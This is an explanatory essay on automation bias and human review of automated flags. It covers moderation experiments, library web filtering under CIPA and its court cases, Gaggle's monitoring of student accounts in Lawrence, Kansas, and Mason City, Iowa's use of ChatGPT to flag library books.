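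One version of the assistant recommended a single law and gave a reason. Its users chose the right law 86.7% of the time when the advice was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Another version gave arguments for and against several laws without recommending any of them. Its users chose the right law 82% of the time when the arguments favoured the correct law and 74% when the researchers had made them favour a wrong one. The second version therefore prevented many errors. Its users were slightly less accurate when the AI was right, though this difference was statistically uncertain. When the advice was correct, they also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204 for the first version.

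Wrong suggestions misled people most easily when they were nearly right, such as a law against inciting crime when the hate speech law applied. People found it easier to reject a law that had nothing to do with the post. A book reviewer might similarly catch a flag for a scene that isn't in the novel but accept one that exaggerates an actual scene.

Both test posts were illegal, so these errors were about which law applied, not whether to report a harmless post. Seeing arguments for and against did not make people more restrained. When the AI favoured an overly broad law, 81.5% of those who saw a single recommendation chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 91.7% of those who saw both sides, though that difference could be due to chance.

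In the emissions-data experiment by Beck and colleagues, requiring people to correct any suggestion they rejected led them to accept more wrong ones. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. A school form that requires a written reason for keeping a flagged book, but not for removing it, would similarly make disagreeing with the flag more work than agreeing.

### Disputes between customers and merchants

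Moderators sometimes have to decide which of two people to believe when one may have more power. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people in China to each judge 70 disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a review site. Half of the participants also saw suggestions that they believed came from AI, but the researchers had written them from the verdicts and reasons of the site's volunteer moderators.

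These disputes had no official right answer, so the researchers looked for bias by comparing judgements of a real dispute with judgements of an altered version. The altered version kept the core facts but added one cue to one side's statement, such as a reference to the platform's rules, a threat, an offer of compensation, technical language or a link that led nowhere.

Without suggestions, five cues made people favour the merchant more: citing rules, threats, compensation, technical language and extra length. Some of these had this effect even when the customer used them. One participant said a merchant's threat seemed "normal or official" while a customer's seemed emotional.

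The supposed AI suggestions weakened the effect of threats, compensation, technical language and length. Participants said the suggestions drew their attention to the points in dispute. But citing rules had a larger effect, and support for merchants was 8.3 percentage points higher than in the group without suggestions. The empty links, which had made no significant difference before, now had a significant effect. One participant said links seemed more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although no AI had verified anything. Li and colleagues conclude that people treated the suggestion as a check that someone had already completed.

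If a flag on a novel cites Senate Bill 13, it could have the same effect, because the citation makes it look as if someone has already applied the law. However, the experiment was small and made many comparisons, so some of its findings may be due to chance. Some of the shifts may also be reasonable rather than biased, since a merchant who offers compensation has arguably behaved better.

### Deciding in advance when to trust the model

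Reviewers in these experiments had to resist bad advice one item at a time. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) instead had people make their decision before the classifier was used. In conditional delegation, people identify where a classifier is reliable and let it act only there.

The researchers recruited 240 online workers to act as comment moderators. Each worker searched a collection of comments for a word and, in most versions of the task, saw which of the matching comments the classifier labelled toxic. If the classifier seemed accurate on those comments, the worker added the word to a list of at least ten. The system would then report a comment only if it contained a listed word and the classifier labelled it toxic. A person or another tool could handle comments without a listed word.

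The precision of a worker's whole list is:

precision = (toxic comments that contain a listed word and that the classifier labels toxic) ÷ (all comments that contain a listed word and that the classifier labels toxic)

For comparison, some workers wrote ordinary keyword rules, which report every comment containing a listed word. A keyword rule for "you" would report a huge number of harmless comments, but a delegation rule for the same word worked well on Wikipedia because the classifier was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of "you".

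Lai and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the classifier's training data, and on Reddit comments, which did not. Delegation was more precise than the classifier alone on both sites. It was also more precise than keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the classifier was much weaker. Delegation can prevent some of a poor classifier's worst mistakes, but it can't make up for the classifier's poor performance.

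Showing workers the reasons behind the classifier's labels did not improve their rules. Workers who also saw the words the classifier relied on most wrote rules faster, but their lists for Reddit were less precise than those of workers who saw only the labels. The researchers suspect that people copied common words they were shown, including a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly. This looks like automation bias at an earlier stage, with people relying on the classifier's output to decide where to trust it.

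Under conditional delegation, people don't approve flags individually, so they can't rubber-stamp them, but one bad rule produces the same mistake in every item it covers. Lai and colleagues designed the method for large numbers of relatively low-stakes decisions, such as hiding comments. Removing a book from a school is more serious. A library could more safely use the method only to decide which books need no further review, such as mathematics textbooks the classifier clears, and have people read everything the classifier flags.

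### Sending disputed cases to a panel

When one moderator decides each case, the outcome can depend on who reviews it. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits of large Reddit communities, in which pairs of reviewers disagreed on 13% of comments in one audit and 23% in the other. Having several people review everything would reduce this inconsistency, but volunteer moderators don't have the time.

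The Venire system uses a model to find the cases where a panel of moderators would help most. The model learns how each moderator tends to rule from a log of past decisions, then predicts how every member of the team would vote on a new comment. Venire recommends a panel if the predicted votes are divided, or if most of them go against the decision a moderator has just made. If that moderator chooses to start a panel, the comment stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see how others voted until they have voted themselves.

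The researchers first tested the idea in simulations with comments that several people had already labelled. Their most effective method gave each case a priority score:

priority = |first vote − predicted share of the team voting to remove|

The first vote counts as 1 if it is to remove the comment and 0 if it is to keep it. If a moderator votes to remove a comment and the model predicts that only 20% of the team would agree, the score is 0.8 and the case goes near the front of the panel queue. A second person then votes, and if the two disagree, a third breaks the tie.

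In a simulation using a large collection of toxicity ratings, sending just over 30% of cases to a panel made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. About 60% had to go to a panel when the labels came from people applying a real Reddit rule against rudeness. Choosing the cases on which the model expected the most even split uncovered disagreements but did little for consistency, because the result of adding another vote to an evenly split team is close to random.

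Venire predicts colleagues' opinions and does not label comments as rule-breaking, but its predictions can still give an unsure moderator a reason not to seek a second opinion. Six moderators tried it on real comments. Five said the predictions affected whether they started a panel of colleagues to review a comment, and three said the predictions did not affect their own view of the comment. Four used agreement with the model as a reason not to start a panel. One said that if they were unsure about a comment and the prediction seemed certain, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts".

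A school version would also learn staff habits from its records. If staff had approved nearly every past flag, the model would predict that they would all approve the next one, and it would rarely recommend a panel. Even then, panel members under the same pressure from their superiors might all vote to remove a harmless book.

### When there is no agreed right answer

To count errors, researchers need a standard to compare decisions with. The Google study used experts, who may have seen the same hints as the people they were checking. The German experiment used case law, which is authoritative but covers only questions that courts have addressed. Venire's simulations used the majority vote, which is a fair measure of consistency but counts a lone dissenter as wrong even when that reviewer has read the rule more carefully than everyone else.

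Comparing a machine's labels with human answers becomes circular if the people who supplied those answers had seen the machine's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of correct labels found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement among reviewers can also overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestions. For example, three school employees who approve the same list of flags are not giving independent opinions.

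Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, avoided this by keeping people and models apart. The three researchers and 13 language models independently applied the same written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

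An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed with one another most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an average alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the researchers.

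Whether a person accepts or rejects a model's answer therefore doesn't necessarily show whether they deferred to it or caught an error, because the text or the rule is often unclear. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, their agreement with one another (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had not trained together or discussed difficult texts, so a practised team might have agreed more from the start. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, since people and models can make the same mistake.

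They propose reporting a range for texts that remain ambiguous instead of forcing a verdict. The lower end counts all ambiguous texts as outside the category, and the upper end counts them all as inside it. The method assumes that the labels on the clear texts are correct.

A school district could report the same kind of range when it estimates its classifier's precision from a sample of flagged books. Suppose readers check 100 flagged books and find that 15 clearly break the rule, 60 clearly do not, and 25 could reasonably go either way. The precision is then between 15% and 40%. Even if all 25 ambiguous books break the rule, a careful reviewer would reject 60 of the 100 flags.

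## Web filters and file scanners that act before anyone reviews

Web filters and file scanners act before anyone reviews their decisions, whereas Google's video reviewers had to accept a marked segment before it counted as a violation. A filter blocks a page as soon as someone tries to open it, and a scanner can remove a photograph from a student's account. The block or removal stands until a person undoes it, so a librarian or principal who does nothing has in effect approved every flag.

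### The Children's Internet Protection Act

American schools and libraries filter the web largely because of a funding rule in the *Children's Internet Protection Act* (CIPA), which became law in 2000. Schools and public libraries that take discounted internet access through the federal E-rate programme must run a "technology protection measure" on their computers, which in practice means a filter. Libraries that use certain federal grants to pay for internet access must do the same. The filter must block images that are obscene or child pornography and, when a minor is using the computer, images that are "harmful to minors".

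That last category calls for judgement, because an image is harmful to minors only if, among other things, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them when taken as a whole. The Act covers only "visual depictions", whereas filters of the period sorted pages mainly by their text and web addresses. The filters used the vendors' own categories, such as "adult" or "sex", and each library chose which ones to block.

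Congress allowed for mistakes in the *Children's Internet Protection Act*, which says an administrator, supervisor or other authorised person "may disable" the filter "for bona fide research or other lawful purposes". E-rate recipients may do this only while an adult is using the computer. A school can still unblock a harmless page for a student, but it can't turn off the whole filter.

### What the Supreme Court expected of librarians

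The American Library Association and others challenged the rules for libraries, arguing that filters would make public libraries violate their patrons' right to free speech. In 2002 a trial court agreed. Its opinion, reissued as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* (2004), found that each filter the experts had tested wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of pages. The judges did not think unblocking pages on request solved the problem, because some patrons would be too embarrassed to ask.

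The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), but no opinion had the support of five justices. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, argued mainly that librarians have always chosen what to hold, that most leave pornography off their shelves, and that they can make the same choice about the internet.

Rehnquist wrote that even if wrongly blocked pages raised a constitutional difficulty, patrons could easily get around the blocks by asking a librarian to unblock the site or, if they were adults, to disable the filter. He relied on Solicitor General Theodore Olson's assurance that patrons would not have to explain why they were asking. Rehnquist added that the Constitution does not guarantee access to library information without a risk of embarrassment.

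The two justices who supplied the fifth and sixth votes relied much more heavily on the librarian. Anthony Kennedy wrote that if staff would unblock material for an adult "without significant delay, there is little to this case". The trial court had remarked that unblocking might take days and might be unavailable in branches with few staff, but Kennedy did not regard this as a specific finding. He wrote that patrons could bring a separate case if some libraries could not unblock sites.

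Stephen Breyer weighed the harm to speech against the benefit of protecting children, and thought the harm small because an adult needed only to ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn off the filter. He compared the inconvenience to requesting a book from closed stacks or borrowing one from another library. The comparison is a little generous to filters, because a patron may not know what a blocked page contains but can look up a book in the catalogue before requesting it.

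John Paul Stevens made much the same point in dissent, writing that until staff unblock a site, "a patron is unlikely to know what is being hidden" and so can't tell whether it is worth asking for. He likened the law to one that made libraries keep much of their collection in unmarked, locked rooms. Some curious readers would eventually get in, but many wouldn't, and authors would lose readers without finding out.

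David Souter, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, objected that the other justices were counting on staff to disable the filter, when the Act said only that they "may." He also took its reference to lawful purposes to imply that staff could ask patrons for a reason. Souter would have upheld the Act if it had affected only children. He rejected the comparison between filtering and choosing books, arguing that a library that blocks part of an internet connection it has already paid for is more like one that buys an encyclopedia and cuts out pages.

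The Act therefore survived partly because of how the justices expected library staff to behave. They were judging the law as written rather than the practice of any one library, so they did not have to determine how often patrons ask or how quickly staff respond.

### A Washington library that kept its filter on

Souter's worry about the word "may" soon applied to a real library policy. In 2003, the North Central Regional Library District, which covers five counties in Washington State, decided to filter every computer and to refuse to switch the filter off when an adult asked. Staff could still unblock particular sites. A representative said the trustees had considered the issue for six years before adopting the policy, according to HeraldNet's *State high court upholds library use of Internet filters*.

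In 2006 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington sued on behalf of four plaintiffs who had been unable to reach lawful material. According to *A FAQ on Library Filtering Policies in Washington State* (ACLU of Washington, 2012), the filtering policy had hampered adults researching school assignments, looking for businesses and organisations, and reading about subjects of general interest.

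The federal court first asked the Washington Supreme Court whether the policy violated the state constitution. In *Bradburn v. N. Cent. Reg'l Library Dist*, the judges ruled six to three that it did not. Chief Justice Barbara Madsen reasoned, as Rehnquist had, that a library may leave pornography out of its collection and "can make the same choices about Internet access", as quoted in American Libraries' *Ruling* (2010). Justice Tom Chambers rejected that analogy. In his dissent, *Bradburn v. N. Cent. Reg'l Library Dist. (dissenting)*, he wrote that Congress's failed attempts to do "much the same thing" should give the court pause.

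The federal court then ruled in April 2012 that unblocking particular sites or pages for adults on request was enough to satisfy the law. This is a weaker safeguard than the one Olson had described to the Supreme Court. Adults who must ask site by site can't discover blocked material by browsing, as they could with the filter switched off. They have to know in advance which blocked site is worth the trouble of requesting, and staff judge each request.

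The comparison with book selection also assumes that a librarian has considered the material and decided against it. But when a filter blocks a page about firearms or addiction, the librarian may have chosen only a category from a vendor's menu, and possibly nobody at the library or the software company has ever looked at the page. The courts credited the library with professional judgement that it had largely handed to the company.

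### Wrong blocks that nobody reports

The chance that staff will undo a wrong block depends on three things. Someone has to recognise the block as wrong, that person has to ask, and staff have to agree:

share of wrong blocks undone = share recognised × share of those reported × share of those granted

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people recognise half of the wrong blocks they encounter and report a tenth of those, and that staff approve 90% of the requests. Staff would then undo 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5% of the wrong blocks. A library that looked only at its request forms would see the 90% approval rate and might conclude that the safeguard was working well. Because most wrong blocks in this example are never reported, a small number of requests is poor evidence that a filter makes few mistakes.

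The best early evidence on wrong blocks comes from the 2002 trial, where the government's own expert examined the records of filters in public libraries and found that about 6% to 15% of the blocked sites contained nothing that met even the vendors' definitions of sexually explicit content. The sites blocked as sexual included those of a Christian orphanage in Honduras and a Catholic men's group in Nevada. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania also found that most filtering companies had no regular schedule for rechecking old classifications, so a mistake could last until a user complained.

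By that expert's count, the filters' precision was at least 85%, far better than the hypothetical book classifier's 16%. But he used the vendors' broad categories, and precision would have been lower under the Act's narrow legal definitions. NTIA's *Children's Internet Protection Act, Pub. L. 106-554, Study of Technology Protection Measures* (2003), a more favourable government evaluation, concluded that the available technology could meet most, if not all, of schools' needs.

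Twenty years later, the complaints were much the same. The Markup, a nonprofit news site, reported in 2024 that school filters were blocking suicide-prevention sites and pages students needed for homework.

Schools have since added products that monitor what students do as well as where they go online. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *School Surveillance Systems Threaten Student Privacy, New Knight Institute Lawsuit Alleges* describes records of students flagged for opening the text of Genesis, *Romeo and Juliet* and material about Martin Luther King Jr. Keyword lists made the same sort of mistakes in the 1990s. These examples show that such errors persist, but not how common they are.

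Vendors now advertise AI that can take context into account, but outsiders can rarely test it. The Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) found that companies do not disclose their false alert rates, so the public learns them only if a school keeps its own count, as one district in Kansas did.

### What Gaggle scans in Lawrence, Kansas

The company Gaggle monitors student accounts for around 1,500 American school districts. The Lawrence school board voted unanimously in August 2023 to buy its software for $162,000 over three years, and the district switched it on that November. The software scanned students' school email, documents and other files for sexual images and for signs of self-harm, drug use, bullying and violence.

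Lawrence Public Schools' information page, *Gaggle Safety Management System*, told families that Gaggle did not monitor personal or teachers' accounts. But The Budget, the Lawrence High School student newspaper, found that Gaggle scanned files owned by teachers or personal accounts if a student edited them while logged in to a school account. One former editor, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle flagged her after she edited a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

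The Student Press Law Center (2024), a legal aid group for student journalists, understood from the paper's editors that the AI sends a flagged item to a Gaggle employee, who notifies the school if the concern seems real. Gaggle calls these reviewers "trained safety professionals", while the students allege that it outsources the work to contractors, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025).

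The order was different for suspected child pornography. Gaggle removed the image from the student's account without warning, and the school could not view it afterward.

### Photographs the principals could not see

In December 2023, principals called in dozens of art students because Gaggle had flagged their images for alleged nudity. The Budget reported that the administrators could not view the images. They asked the students whether their accounts contained anything Gaggle might flag as sensitive, then sent them back to class.

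Opal Morris, one of the students, told The Washington Post that security guards took her out of class for questioning, which was "very accusatory in the beginning". She later worked out that the missing photograph was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. Other students lost pictures of fully clothed people. The students identified the missing files by comparing their school accounts with their own backups, so a student without a backup might never have known what to ask for. Stevens had raised the same problem about library patrons.

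The school disciplined none of the students called in that day, so administrators either believed them or found no grounds for acting, but the images stayed missing. In *Gaggle & Free Press Rights*, a presentation to the district, Tell, Torkzaban and colleagues (2024) welcomed the discovery that Gaggle had "quarantined, not deleted" the files and asked whether anyone had got one back. According to the newspaper, the students recovered their images after they and their teachers had complained for four months.

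It is hard to accuse the principals of automation bias, which requires a chance to reject the machine's decision. They had no image to judge and seemingly no quick way to restore one. There are good reasons to limit who can view suspected child pornography, but someone with the authority to view the photographs, at Gaggle or elsewhere, could have cleared a picture of a tank top in seconds. If Gaggle's reviewers did look at the photographs first, they made a mistake that no later reviewer could catch.

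In autumn 2024 Suzana Kennedy, another former editor, asked the district for its records of material Gaggle had flagged. After more than a month, administrators told her that Gaggle had been blocking their replies and that they did not know why. She eventually got the records through a teacher.

### Eight hundred non-issues

The records cover November 2023 to September 2024. In that time Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in the district. School officials classified around 800 of them, almost two-thirds, as "nonissues", and Lurye counted more than 200 false alarms caused by homework. Officials reported 18 incidents to the police. One nonissue involved a student who had written "I wanted to kill" in an email to her grandmother about a fly.

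By the officials' reckoning, about one-third of the alerts were correct, even after Gaggle's reviewers had supposedly removed the false positives. Those reviewers don't know the students, and missing a suicidal child would be far worse than forwarding a harmless email, so it makes sense for them to pass on doubtful cases. Their high error rate therefore isn't evidence that they trusted the AI too much.

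A precision of one-third is also respectable when so few messages are dangerous. Gaggle had analysed more than 11 million items by April 2024, and if it had wrongly alerted the school to one in a thousand, the school would have received about 11,000 false alerts.

The same figures suggest that school staff used their judgement on written material. They dismissed about two-thirds of the alerts, while Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1% of their computer's profiles. But staff in the same district left every photograph removal in place for months. They could read a flagged message and question the student, and dismissing the alert usually ended the matter, whereas with photographs they couldn't see the evidence and the removal had already happened.

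Even when administrators dismissed an alert, the student might first have had to explain a figure of speech to them. One student who had run a fitness test in Crocs faced questions after writing that they were "gonna die". Some students told the Post that they now reconsidered their words before writing to a teacher.

### The case for Gaggle

The district bought Gaggle to find students in danger, and officials believe it has done so. A district spokesperson said in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024) that Gaggle had alerted administrators to 31 imminent threats to students' well-being by April 2024. Anthony Lewis, then superintendent, said the information had helped staff "intervene and save lives". Board member Anne Costello told a meeting that sometimes one has to look at "the trade for the greater good".

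Gaggle's spokesperson, Shelby McIntosh Goldman, told the Post that the company supports children's right to free expression, but that to express themselves "they must be alive". Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told the newspaper that such systems can be valuable where school staff are overstretched, though she also warned about the effects of poor implementation.

This argument is serious because many parents would accept several hundred awkward conversations even if only a few of the 31 students would otherwise have gone without help. Nobody has published the comparison needed to show how many would have. Friends, teachers or parents may already have known about some of them, and a district without Gaggle might have found others by different means. Gaggle goes further in its marketing, claiming to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital-rights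 group, criticises that figure because Gaggle designed the measure itself.

Gaggle can also miss danger. *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the software failed to detect test messages about self-harm written by student journalists in Lawrence. A counsellor who assumes it will catch every warning sign could commit an omission error, and the 31 successes would make that assumption more tempting. The Budget also found that Gaggle held back flagged emails, which could delay a student's request for help.

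The benefits depend on what adults do with an alert. Tennessee police arrested a 13-year-old girl in 2023 over an offensive joke that Gaggle had flagged in a school chat. A state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so anyone handling the alert had little chance to consider the context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the system as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment".

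Saving lives is also a much stronger argument for alerts than for removals. Telling a counsellor about a despairing message may protect a student, but removing a harmless portrait from an art portfolio protects nobody. The district could have kept the alerts while giving students notice and a quick way to get their work back.

More human review would mean more people reading students' private writing. Reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked a Washington State district for records about Gaggle and inadvertently received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could read without a password, according to The Independent. A few trained reviewers with authority to restore files would expose less of this writing than a long chain of people who can only pass a flag along.

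### The students' lawsuit

In April 2024, after five months of argument, the district agreed to exempt student journalists from the scanning. The students allege that it never honoured the agreement. Nine current and former students sued in August 2025, claiming that the district had violated their First Amendment right to free speech and their Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches and seizures. They asked for damages and a court order to stop the district from using Gaggle.

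The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2025) lists the school board, the district and an assistant principal, Greg Farley, as defendants. The students later added the high school's principal, Quentin Rials, as a defendant. They did not sue Gaggle, although its software had removed the photographs.

The district denies any wrongdoing. Its lawyers argue that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on school-owned platforms, and that the software "merely flagged and temporarily quarantined" files, as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. They add that students were free to use Microsoft 365, which the district provided and did not scan. The quarantine was temporary, but the students spent four months getting their images back. Until a file is returned, a quarantine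 with no set end and no notice to its owner works much like a deletion.

The district also argues that CIPA permitted the scanning and "perhaps even required" it. This argument has some basis, because the Act requires schools that receive E-rate discounts to monitor minors' online activities. The Student Press Law Center answers that nothing in the Act requires schools to scan documents students store on a school drive, and that the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the Act, has said it does not require schools to track internet use. The district's position is harder to defend because, on its own information page, the district distinguishes Gaggle from a web filter, which the Act plainly requires.

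In autumn 2025 the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote or an announcement. An internal memo limits the new software's monitoring to self-harm, violent or threatening content, and inappropriate images in students' Google accounts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. The district's lawyers then argued that part of the case should be dismissed because the Gaggle contract had ended.

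Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument in April 2026. She wrote that, apart from the change of vendor, the defendants had "not ceased or altered their challenged behavior". She allowed the First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district to continue, as reported in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She dropped the board from the case because it is not legally separate from the district. Students who had graduated could no longer seek an order against the monitoring, since it no longer affected them.

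Vratil also dismissed the claims against Farley and Rials. Bloomberg Law's *Kansas School District Officials Shed AI Free Speech Suit* reports that Farley had allegedly questioned students about the flagged photography assignments, but the students could not show that this was clearly unlawful. Public employees have qualified immunity, which protects them from personal liability unless they violate a clearly established right. Courts have had little opportunity to establish such rights for a technology this new. The district is now the only remaining defendant in the claims over the removals.

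The students have already won a dispute over their request for records on the switch to ManagedMethods, which the district took months to respond to. In June 2026 Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, 2026). She later set the legal fees that the district must pay at more than $113,000 (Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, 2026). The court has scheduled a jury trial of the constitutional claims for January 4, 2027, and expects it to last eight to ten days.

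## Mason City, Iowa, where a school district asked ChatGPT about its books

In Lawrence, principals could not open the photographs that Gaggle had removed. But in August 2023, administrators in Mason City, a district of about 3,500 students in northern Iowa, could read the books ChatGPT flagged because their own libraries held them. They announced the removal of 19 titles and read some of them afterward. Deborah Caldwell-Stone, director of the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, said no district had relied on AI in this way before (Pendharkar, *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, 2023).

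### Senate File 496 and its deadlines

Iowa Governor Kim Reynolds signed Senate File 496 on May 26, 2023. The law limits school libraries to "age-appropriate" material, which excludes anything with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act." The ban covers six kinds of sex act, according to AP (2026). The Bible and other religious texts are exempt, according to Jensen's *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books* (2026).

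This rule is narrower than the Texas ban on "patently offensive" material, but harsher in one way, because a single passage is enough to exclude a book, however serious the rest of it is. Whether a book breaks the rule also looks like a question of fact, which helps explain why someone might ask a chatbot. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent who ran the review, called the age-appropriateness requirement "pretty subjective" and the sex-act test "more objective", according to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023).

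The law took effect on July 1, 2023, but its penalties did not start until January 1, 2024. A first violation brings a written warning. Employees who knowingly break the law can face a hearing before the state's educational examiners, who can discipline them. The state education department's summary of the new laws, published on July 28, contained no advice on how to comply. The department told Education Week that each district had to write its own policies.

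### From several lists to 19 titles

Exman and her colleagues first merged several lists of commonly challenged books. They then removed books challenged for reasons other than sexual content, followed by those the district did not own. Pendharkar reports that almost 50 titles remained. In *"Friday Night Lights" no longer banned in Mason City schools*, newspaper columnist Hlas (2023) puts the number at more than 100, which may be the count from an earlier stage.

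For each title, staff asked ChatGPT whether the book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". Exman has also given the question without "or depiction". Both versions are close to the law's wording, but neither included the legal definition, so the question did not limit the answer to the six acts the law covers. Staff also supplied only the titles, not the books. Simon Willison, a software developer quoted in early coverage, said frequent users would instantly see that such a prompt was unlikely to produce reliable results. In *An Iowa school district is using ChatGPT*, Willison (2023) asked how the model could give a useful answer about a book if it had never processed the full text.

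ChatGPT answered yes for 19 titles, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, Theodore Dreiser's *An American Tragedy* and *Gossip Girl*. In an essay for The New York Times, Exman wrote that each of these answers was a "Yes, but", followed by a remark about the scene's literary value or context. The law has no exception for literary value or context, so staff disregarded these remarks. The district announced it would remove the 19 books from its libraries for grades 7 to 12 and store them in its administrative centre while it waited for guidance.

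### What staff checked, and when

Exman's first check of ChatGPT's answers was light. She compared them with what she knew of the books she had read or taught, then showed the list to the district's teacher librarian, who found nothing on it surprising. Three of the titles turned out to be wrongly flagged. Asking a librarian whether anything looks odd mostly tests a book's reputation, and these books had reached the list because someone had already objected to their sexual content.

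One of the three was *Friday Night Lights*, H.G. Bissinger's 1990 account of a Texas high school football team. Bissinger protested that it depicted no sex acts. *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer on August 18, 2023, reported that specialists were by then reading the flagged books and that school was due to start the following Wednesday. Exman, a former English teacher who had read *Friday Night Lights* years earlier, reread it and put it back. The district also reinstated two novels, *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian* by Sherman Alexie and *Killing Mr. Griffin* by Lois Duncan. The other 16 titles stayed off the shelves.

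Staff did not read all 19 books. Exman said they tried to verify specific passages and could do so for 13 of the books through websites such as Book Looks and Common Sense Media, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iowa schools will reverse ‘Friday Night Lights’ ban after backlash* (2023). Of the other six, they read some in part, using detailed summaries to find the chapters they needed, and read the others in full.

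A website that quotes the offending passage is decent evidence under a law whose only test is whether such a passage exists. A general description is much weaker evidence because ChatGPT may have learned about the book from the same kind of review, so the two sources would not be independent. At least one of the three false flags, and perhaps all three, came from the six books that staff checked against the text. If all three did, half of the flags that staff checked by reading were wrong. The other 13 flags would not necessarily have the same error rate, since staff probably turned to reading when they found no clear passage on the websites.

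If the district's final decisions were correct, 16 of ChatGPT's 19 flags were right, a precision of 84%. That is respectable for a chatbot working from titles, but much of it was due to the shortlist. Staff had kept only books that someone had challenged over sex, and about a third of those broke the rule. ChatGPT wrongly flagged three of the roughly 34 that did not, or about 9%. At that rate, in the hypothetical library of 20,000 books where 1% break the rule, it would produce about 1,750 false flags and at most 200 correct ones, a precision of around 10%. The real false-flag rate across a whole library would probably be lower, since an algebra textbook is easier to clear than a novel that has been challenged over sex.

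This arithmetic holds only if ChatGPT was right about the 30 or so titles it cleared. Exman's account mentions no check of those books, and a missed sex act in one of them would be an omission error. Books that had never appeared on a list of challenged titles got even less scrutiny. This was a problem for a district that wanted to show full compliance, but it benefited students.

### "Minimal time and energy"

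Exman said it was "simply not feasible to read every book and filter for these new requirements", and that the district had "more important things to do" than protect children from books. She told Popular Science that she wanted "a defensible process" and a good-faith effort to comply with "minimal time and energy". She told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "I don't want to be removing any books," and said she was trying to protect teachers from a law that held them personally liable.

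Much of the district's case for using ChatGPT is persuasive. The district has nine school libraries and hundreds of classroom libraries, and the classroom books are often uncatalogued because teachers pick them up at garage sales and second-hand bookshops. Nobody could have read all of them over a summer. No one in Mason City had asked for removals, and the district searched back 20 years without finding a formal challenge from a parent, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I*.

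Staff could have avoided relying on ChatGPT without reading every book. Once they had narrowed the list to about 50 titles, people could have checked those instead of a chatbot. Staff did check the 19 flagged books within about two weeks of the first news reports, using the websites for most of them, and they could have done so before announcing anything. The deadline was also less pressing than it sounded. Superintendent Pat Hamilton acknowledged that the district knew the penalties would not begin until January. The district still had a fair reason not to wait, since the law itself was already in force.

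Caldwell-Stone thought the district should have used its existing procedure, under which the superintendent convenes a committee within two weeks of an objection and the committee makes a recommendation within five school days of meeting. Hamilton replied that a committee's view would not have mattered, because the district would still risk breaking the law if the committee voted to keep a book with a sex act in it. That is a good answer for *Beloved*, but a committee that read *Friday Night Lights* could have found that the law did not apply to it.

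Exman's most interesting defence is that she used AI "to try to keep books". In her essay she says other districts told teachers to remove any book they hadn't read or couldn't fully remember, and that a former student who now teaches elsewhere in Iowa had emptied three of her five classroom shelves. "I saw an odious path, and I tried to take a less-horrible one," she told USA Today. Compared with those removals, her method protected a good number of books, clearing more than 30 suspect titles. It is unclear whether it did better than a librarian would have with a list of 50 books and two free weeks.

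### The critics

PEN America called the decision "deeply misguided". Its digital policy lead, Liz Woolery, said that generative AI can miss the nuances of context and intent, and that using it would speed up censorship. Her point about nuance is true but applies mostly to the law, because Senate File 496 gives context no weight and even a reader with perfect judgement would have had to remove *Beloved*. Her warning about speed has held up better, as districts in Texas have since screened books with AI too.

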